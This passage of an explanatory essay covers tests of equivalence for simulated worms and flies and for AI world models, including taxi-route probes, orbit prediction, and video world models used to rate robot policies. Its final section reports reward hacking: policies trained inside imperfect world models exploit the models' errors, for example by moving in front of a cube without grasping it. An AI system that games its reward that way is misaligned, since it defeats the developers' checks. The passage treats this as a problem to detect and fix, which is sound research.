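Eon's announcement shows why a framework would help. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) gives the uploaded fly "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues reported the same share of correct predictions for their brain model, which had no body, so the figure does not mean that the embodied fly behaves like a real one 91 percent of the time. The announcement also gives no margin, range of situations or time limit for the claim.

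### Could behaviour ever be enough?

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that success criteria for brain emulation almost certainly must include internal states. It compares testing only the outputs to judging a clock by its display, which might show the right time because someone is feeding it a list of times. A model might likewise pass a behavioural test by looking up each answer in a table. Carboncopies therefore wants testers to check whether a simulated fly has the same internal compass dynamics as a real one, and whether its neurons behave correctly even when the fly isn't performing a task.

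A lookup table could realistically pass a short, narrow test. A table covering every sequence of up to ten presses on four buttons needs about 1.4 million entries, which fit easily on a phone. For sequences of 100 presses, it would need more than 10⁶⁰. A model that keeps passing in new situations over a long period can't be looking everything up, so it must be calculating its responses. But it may calculate them differently from the animal, as with the worm connectome that walked in a fly's body.

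Checking a model's internal parts against the animal's can't safely replace behavioural tests either. Yudkowsky warns that errors too small to matter in one neuron can add up if they all point in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 equal synapses each release 1 percent too much or too little serotonin. The total is typically off by 0.01 percent if the errors are random, but by 1 percent if every synapse releases too much. A test that allowed each synapse an error of 1 percent would pass the model in both cases.

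A tester also has to judge which internal states are important enough to preserve. The model of the toy worm kept track of whether the number of head touches was odd or even, but nobody would call a worm model wrong for leaving that out. Yudkowsky makes the same point about brains. A brain could be said to calculate whether its number of synapse activations is odd or even, but we don't consider that one of its functions.

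Much of the dispute disappears once researchers specify which inputs and outputs the claim covers. If the inputs are touches and the outputs are movements, behavioural evidence is enough in principle to show equivalence, because the claim covers only behaviour. Internal recordings are then useful as extra evidence about untested situations. If the inputs also include silencing any neuron, and the outputs include every neuron's activity, a model can be equivalent only if it has something corresponding to each neuron. An emulation has to meet this second standard, at its stated level of detail.

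Consciousness is harder to assess this way because there is no agreed way to measure it. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, writes that an emulation meant to replace part or all of someone's brain would have to preserve their subjective sense of self, and that the criteria for this depend on assumptions about the philosophy of mind. Someone who thinks the right functional organisation is enough for experience will accept evidence that someone who thinks biology is essential will not, and no behavioural test can settle that disagreement.

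### Learning and memory

A model with fixed connections could match an animal perfectly for five minutes and fail the next day, because the animal would have learned something and the model cannot learn. Seung points out that an uploaded person whose connections could not change would be unable to store new memories or learn new skills. In a real nervous system, connections strengthen and weaken, and neurons form new synapses and grow new branches. Models of these changes are cruder than models of electrical signals.

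One ability to test is learning. The tester gives the model and a group of animals the same training and compares how quickly they improve, which stimuli they confuse and how soon they forget. If a memory lasts a day in the animal, the simulation has to run for a simulated day.

Behavioural tests can also check whether the model contains what one particular animal had learned. Linssen and Koene note that if memories are stored in synapses, missing some synapses when reconstructing a connectome could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does. To test this, researchers could train some flies to prefer smell A and others to prefer smell B, then map their brains. Modellers who didn't know how each fly was trained would use the maps to predict its preference. Someone guessing at random would get five out of five right only about 3 percent of the time. A generic model of the species could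 not pass, because it would make the same prediction for every fly.

### A checklist for one worm behaviour

When someone taps a worm's dish, the worm usually backs up for a moment. If the taps continue, it responds less and less, a simple kind of learning called habituation. With suitable training, the effect can last for at least a day. A claim that a model is equivalent to real worms in this behaviour could specify:

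| Item | Entry for the tap response |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predicting how habituation depends on the timing of taps |
| Animals | Young adult hermaphrodites of one laboratory strain, all at the same temperature |
| Range of situations | Weak to strong taps, 10 to 60 seconds apart, after 0 to 30 earlier taps and up to 24 hours' rest, in fed or briefly starved worms |
| Response | Whether the worm backs up within two seconds |
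| Margin | 10 percentage points, chosen to be smaller than the effects of timing under study |
| Time limit | 25 hours from the first tap |
| Held-out data | The modellers freeze the model before anyone collects the test data |
| Sampling | 30 combinations of conditions, drawn at random from the range |
| Statistical test | An equivalence test for each combination |
| Baselines | A simple curve fitted to earlier habituation data, and the same model with rewired connections |
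| Adversary | A second team searches the model and picks 10 more combinations within the range |
| Perturbations | Killing touch neurons and some randomly chosen neurons, if the claim extends to damaged worms |
| Failure | Any combination in which the difference is clearly larger than the margin |

These choices determine how many real worms are needed. Each worm either backs up or doesn't, so checking the model's probability of backing up takes many of them. Modellers can simulate enough worms to make the model's own sampling error negligible, which leaves only the sampling error in the real ones. In the worst case, where worms respond half the time, giving a perfect model a 90 percent chance of passing all 30 tests requires about 520 new worms for each combination, or 15,600 in total. That is less than a third of the 50,000 worms a year that Haspel and colleagues expect one automated setup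 to handle in their planned light-stimulation experiments.

An inconclusive result in one combination counts as neither a pass nor a failure, and resolving it requires testing more worms. If the model passes all 30 combinations, it probably fails in less than about 10 percent of the combinations in the range. That bound is slightly optimistic, because any of the passes could be a mistake. The baselines show how much the wiring contributes to the prediction. If the fitted curve also passes, the model is still equivalent to the worm in this behaviour, but its neurons add nothing to the prediction.

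The modellers could then claim that, for taps within this range, their model backs up about as often as young adult worms of this strain for up to 25 hours. The claim would not cover how far the worms crawl, how they respond to smells or what happens on the third day.

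## Can AI world models be tested in the same way?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an agent's actions. The environment can be a board game, a city's streets or a table with a robot arm above it. Like a simulated worm, a world model stands in for something real, so engineers need to know when they can trust it. Most of the tests for simulated nervous systems have a counterpart for world models, and some are much easier to run.

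### What world models are for

An agent can use a world model to plan. It predicts the results of several sequences of actions, then carries out the one with the best predicted result. A developer can also train an agent inside the model, where its mistakes do no real damage.

World models can also replace robots in tests of a policy, the program that turns a robot's camera images and instructions into movements. Comparing policies on real robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. In a video world model, the policy chooses a movement, the model generates the images that the robot's cameras would show next, and the policy responds to them. This repeats until the task is finished or time runs out.

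### What takes the place of the animal

| Testing a simulated nervous system | Testing a world model |
|---|---|
| The living animal | The real environment |
| Its behaviour | What the environment does after a sequence of actions |
| A perturbation | A different action, or a changed scene, from the same starting point |
| The noise ceiling | Agreement between repeated runs of the real environment |
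| The connectome | The environment's rules, such as a street map or the law of gravity |

Unlike researchers studying a worm, those testing an AI world model can often sample its environment at will and restart a game or physics simulator from exactly the same state as many times as they like. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) describes how to use this to check counterfactual predictions, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The researcher copies the simulator's state partway through a run, continues the copy with different actions, and compares the result with the model's prediction. This is harder with real robots, because researchers can't return objects such as cups to exactly the same place.

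A world model also differs from an emulation in that it need not share the internal mechanism of the thing it models. A world model of a kitchen does not need anything corresponding to friction, as long as it correctly predicts the results of any action a robot might take there. The right standard is therefore usually behavioural equivalence over a stated range of scenes and actions. The mechanism still matters indirectly, because a model that relies on shortcuts may fail when the agent does something new.

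### Taxi routes without a map

An early test for such shortcuts used taxi rides in Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes between real pick-up and drop-off points and wrote each as a list of compass directions. They trained transformers to predict the next direction, then tested whether the models had worked out the layout of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets without ever seeing a map.

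The models did very well on ordinary tests. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. But legal moves can be weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues describe a game like Connect 4 played on a board with 1,000 rows until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

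Vafa and colleagues therefore looked several moves ahead, using the idea behind formal state equivalence. The state of a trip is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. Let *q*(*s*) be the state after the directions *s*, and *L*(*s*) the set of continuations that the model treats as possible. A model that had recovered the map would satisfy:

$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; L(s_1) = L(s_2) \qquad\qquad q(s_1) \ne q(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; L(s_1) \ne L(s_2)$$

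The first condition tests whether the model merges equivalent states. The second tests whether it separates different ones, and the researchers also checked that it separated them by the right continuations. Finally, they introduced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal turns and letting it carry on:

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
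| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Merges equivalent states | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Finds the real differences between states | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The shortest-route model's low score for finding differences is partly expected. A model of shortest routes should give legal but roundabout routes almost no probability, and the test counts those routes as missed. This doesn't explain why the model failed to merge equivalent states, or why its performance collapsed when one turn in ten was a detour.

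The random-route model is harder to judge. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Yet the model still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time with detours at half of all turns. A model with an incoherent map can evidently navigate quite robustly, so a poor score on the state tests suggests that a model may fail but doesn't prove that it will.

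### What does a model assume when it learns something new?

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested models by teaching them new tasks. They call their method an inductive bias probe. Suppose a model has learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers give each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and train a copy of the model on 100 examples. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, and then look at how the copies label new games. If the original model organises its knowledge around the board, each copy should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and the copies should often give different labels to different positions:

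$$\text{respects state} = P(\text{same label} \mid \text{same position})$$
$$\text{distinguishes state} = 1 - P(\text{same label} \mid \text{different positions})$$

The best-known experiment used planets. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. For new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance *r* between them:

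$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The transformer's force predictions were poor. Software that searches for formulas found a different, nonsensical law in each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which force did not depend on distance. A simple method that knew each planet's true state recovered the right law from the same data, so the task was possible. The transformer had learned to predict orbits almost perfectly without organising that knowledge around gravity.

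Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the way the transformer received its data. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. What it learned then depended on how much history it could see. The table shows how accurately a simple linear formula could read each quantity from the network's internal activity:

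| Positions the network sees | Shape of the ellipse (*R*²) | Force (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

Given a long history of positions, the network appears to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, it appears to calculate the force, as Isaac Newton did. The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. It is therefore the better world model for undisturbed orbits, although it is further from the mechanism. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based network would cope with situations unlike the training data, such as a planet knocked off course, but this is still speculation.

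Neither method of looking for a mechanism is conclusive. Reading a quantity from a network's activity does not show that the network uses it. The inductive bias probe avoids that problem but can miss useful knowledge. In Vafa and colleagues' Othello experiments, a transformer trained on the game scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. Yet training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 percent on a new task, judging which player had more pieces on the board.

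### Does the video match what the robot did?

The most direct test of a video world model is to replay a real robot's actions in it. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the first image of a recording and the exact movements the robot made, then compares the resulting video with the real one. The robots pick fruit, hang towels, pour water and pull drawers. Recordings made under human control last about two minutes, and about 40 percent of the attempts in them fail. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the model's video shows a successful grasp.

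An AI judge checks whether each attempt in the video ends in the right physical state, such as a cup held by the gripper. A separate score measures whether the arm and objects are in the right places along the way. These are the results for one of the robots, out of 100:

| Model | Right physical state, first 30 seconds | Right physical state, whole recording | Right positions, first 30 seconds | Right positions, whole recording |
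|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

Every model becomes less accurate the longer it runs, as nervous-system models do when they run on their own predictions. Cosmos 3 predicts the positions of the arm and objects fairly well for half a minute, but not for two minutes.

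About 60 percent of attempts succeed, so a model that showed every attempt succeeding would be right about 60 percent of the time. Over whole recordings, the best model's physical score is no higher than that, and the other models score lower. This comparison is rough because the judge checks several details of each attempt. GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage on this robot because it had trained on a similar one. On a different robot, its lead over the next-best model in the overall 30-second score fell from 20 points to 7.

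The choice of score can hide such failures. Ma and colleagues compared automatic measures of video quality with human ratings of whether each simulated trial matched the real one. Some measures of visual stability correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.42 and −0.45), because a video in which nothing moves is perfectly stable even though it ignores the robot's actions. Such a video is like a forecast that always repeats a neuron's last value.

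### Actions that should fail

World models tend to predict too many successes, often because of their training data. *VLAW* (2026) reports this problem in models trained only on expert demonstrations, and finds that adding recordings of a policy's own attempts, including failures, makes their predictions much more realistic. An expert almost never closes the gripper beside the cup, so expert demonstrations contain little data on what happens after a miss.

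Testers can check whether a world model wrongly predicts success by giving it actions that ought to fail. In *DreamTrue* (2026), researchers replayed 240 sequences of actions from four policies and compared the outcomes with those in a conventional physics simulator. The standard model's success rates were wrong by 12.9 percentage points on average, mainly because it predicted success for grasps that should have failed. Extra training on counterfactual actions cut the error to 7.1 points.

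A fair test of a world model needs both altered actions that still succeed and altered actions that fail, just as a perturbation test needs neurons that have no effect. Otherwise, a model could do well simply by being more pessimistic. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers labelled every altered action in the training data as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model became less optimistic, but also worse at telling good actions from bad ones. The average gap between its ratings of successful and failing actions was 0.10, compared with 0.28 when the labels were correct.

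Predictions for different actions should also be consistent with each other. If a gentle push barely moves a box in one video, a hard push from the same start shouldn't send it flying as though it were empty. *OneWorld* (2026) tests whether one set of physical properties can explain several predicted futures that start from the same scene. A model can fail this test even if each video looks plausible on its own.

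### Rating robot policies inside a world model

When a world model replaces the robot in a test, it mainly needs to evaluate each policy correctly. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model reproduced arm movements well and was less reliable with objects, but still ranked policies correctly. Later studies usually report the correlation between success rates in the model and in reality.

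In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted a video generator to test robot policies and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The predictions ranked eight versions of a policy accurately on familiar tasks. The team also edited the scenes, for example by adding soft toys or replacing the object the robot had to pick up, and then built similar scenes for the real robot. For their best policy, predicted and real success rates in these scenes had a correlation of 0.86, but this figure is based on only a handful of conditions. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, each trial lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated videos.

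The same system revealed some dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. The team repeated the scene with props and a real robot, which did the same. Finding hazards is a good use of an imperfect model, because a real trial can confirm each one. If the model finds none, that is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe.

Other correlations with real trials are as high or higher. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, and *Physical Canvas* (2026) reports an average of 0.89 over four tasks for the better of its two versions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 situations, but its model replayed actions recorded on the real robots. This is an easier test than a full loop. If a real robot dropped a cup and reached for it again, the recording already contained the second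 reach, so the model did not have to produce images that would lead the policy to try again.

A high correlation can also hide large errors. Suppose a model's predicted success rate depends on the real one like this:

$$\text{predicted} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{real}$$

The correlation is then a perfect 1, but a policy that never works gets a predicted success rate of 50 percent. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared two world models with a conventional simulator and found a milder version of this pattern. Both world models overestimated success, most of all for the weakest policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike.

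### When the ranking is wrong

World models can also rank robot policies in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) rated three policies inside five world models. With a fast setting that generates each image in two steps, models trained only to reconstruct images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. The two models trained to make their internal states predictable over time kept the right order.

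The most thorough evidence of failure comes from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*. They tested five policies on 20 tasks and compared seven world models with a conventional simulator. Besides counting successes, they recorded the stage at which each attempt failed, such as grasping or placing an object. They also ran the simulator a second time and compared it with itself, which plays the role of a noise ceiling. The table shows the correlation across policies, averaged over tasks:

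| | Success rate | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, run again | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| A2World | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cosmos | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.12 |

A negative correlation means the model tended to rate better policies lower. Even DW05, the best at comparing success rates, was almost useless for finding where each policy went wrong.

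These correlations are far below the 0.9 or so in other studies, perhaps partly because of how the policies were compared. Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task, and three of their five policies were the same one trained on different amounts of data. Some other studies pool several tasks or levels of difficulty, which can raise a model's correlation if it correctly predicts that policies do worse on harder tasks, even if it can't predict which of two policies is better. The within-task correlation is therefore the relevant one for choosing between similar policies for a single task.

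Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy fail. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four of the seven world models predicted that the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across 60 such changes, 95 percent of the models' predictions underestimated the effect. The researchers had picked changes with large effects, so these are hard cases, but they are also the cases a safety tester most wants to find.

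An inaccurate world model can still be useful for choosing between policies. If it overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 points, the ranking stays the same. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) reports that world models can preserve rankings but be poor at reducing the number of real trials needed for an accurate success rate. The paper recommends testing separately whether a model ranks policies correctly, predicts accurate success rates, and reduces the number of real trials needed.

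### Agents that exploit the model's mistakes

Rating a fixed set of policies is easier than training a new one, because training is a search for whatever the model rates highly. If some odd movement earns a high rating only because of an error in the model, the search may find it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let *V* be a policy's expected reward. A world model is exploitable if, for some pair of policies π₁ and π₂:

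$$V_{\text{model}}(\pi_1) > V_{\text{model}}(\pi_2) \quad \text{but} \quad V_{\text{real}}(\pi_1) < V_{\text{real}}(\pi_2)$$

The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan and still avoid a looser form of exploitation.

Suppose 1,000 policies each succeed half the time, and a world model's estimates of their success rates are right on average, with random errors of about 5 percentage points. If a developer picks the policy with the highest estimate, that estimate will typically be about 66 percent. A test on ten randomly chosen policies would have shown only that the model is unbiased and usually accurate to within a few points. Training considers far more than 1,000 possibilities, and a systematic flaw in the model, unlike random errors, can distort the results repeatedly.

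*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes a robot arm policy that was trained inside a world model and learned to move in front of a cube instead of grasping it properly, because the world model did not represent such near misses accurately. The researchers collected more examples of these movements and retrained the world model. A policy trained in the improved model then grasped the cube more precisely.

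Developers can also try to catch exploitation during training. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), an AI judge checks the generated videos and rewards success. When a video shows a success, the system generates it again and discards the attempt if the judge calls the second version a failure. This removes successes that depend on chance in the video generator, but it would not remove an error that the model makes every time.

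The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls exploitation the most stringent test of a learned simulator's reliability. The test is similar to the mouse experiments with images designed to excite a neuron. The tester trains a policy to do as well as possible inside the world model, runs it on the real robot, and compares the two success rates. If the model passes, training found no serious errors to exploit, at least with that method on those tasks. Developers who retrain the model on the failures have to repeat the test with a newly trained policy, because the old one was not trained to exploit the errors that remain.
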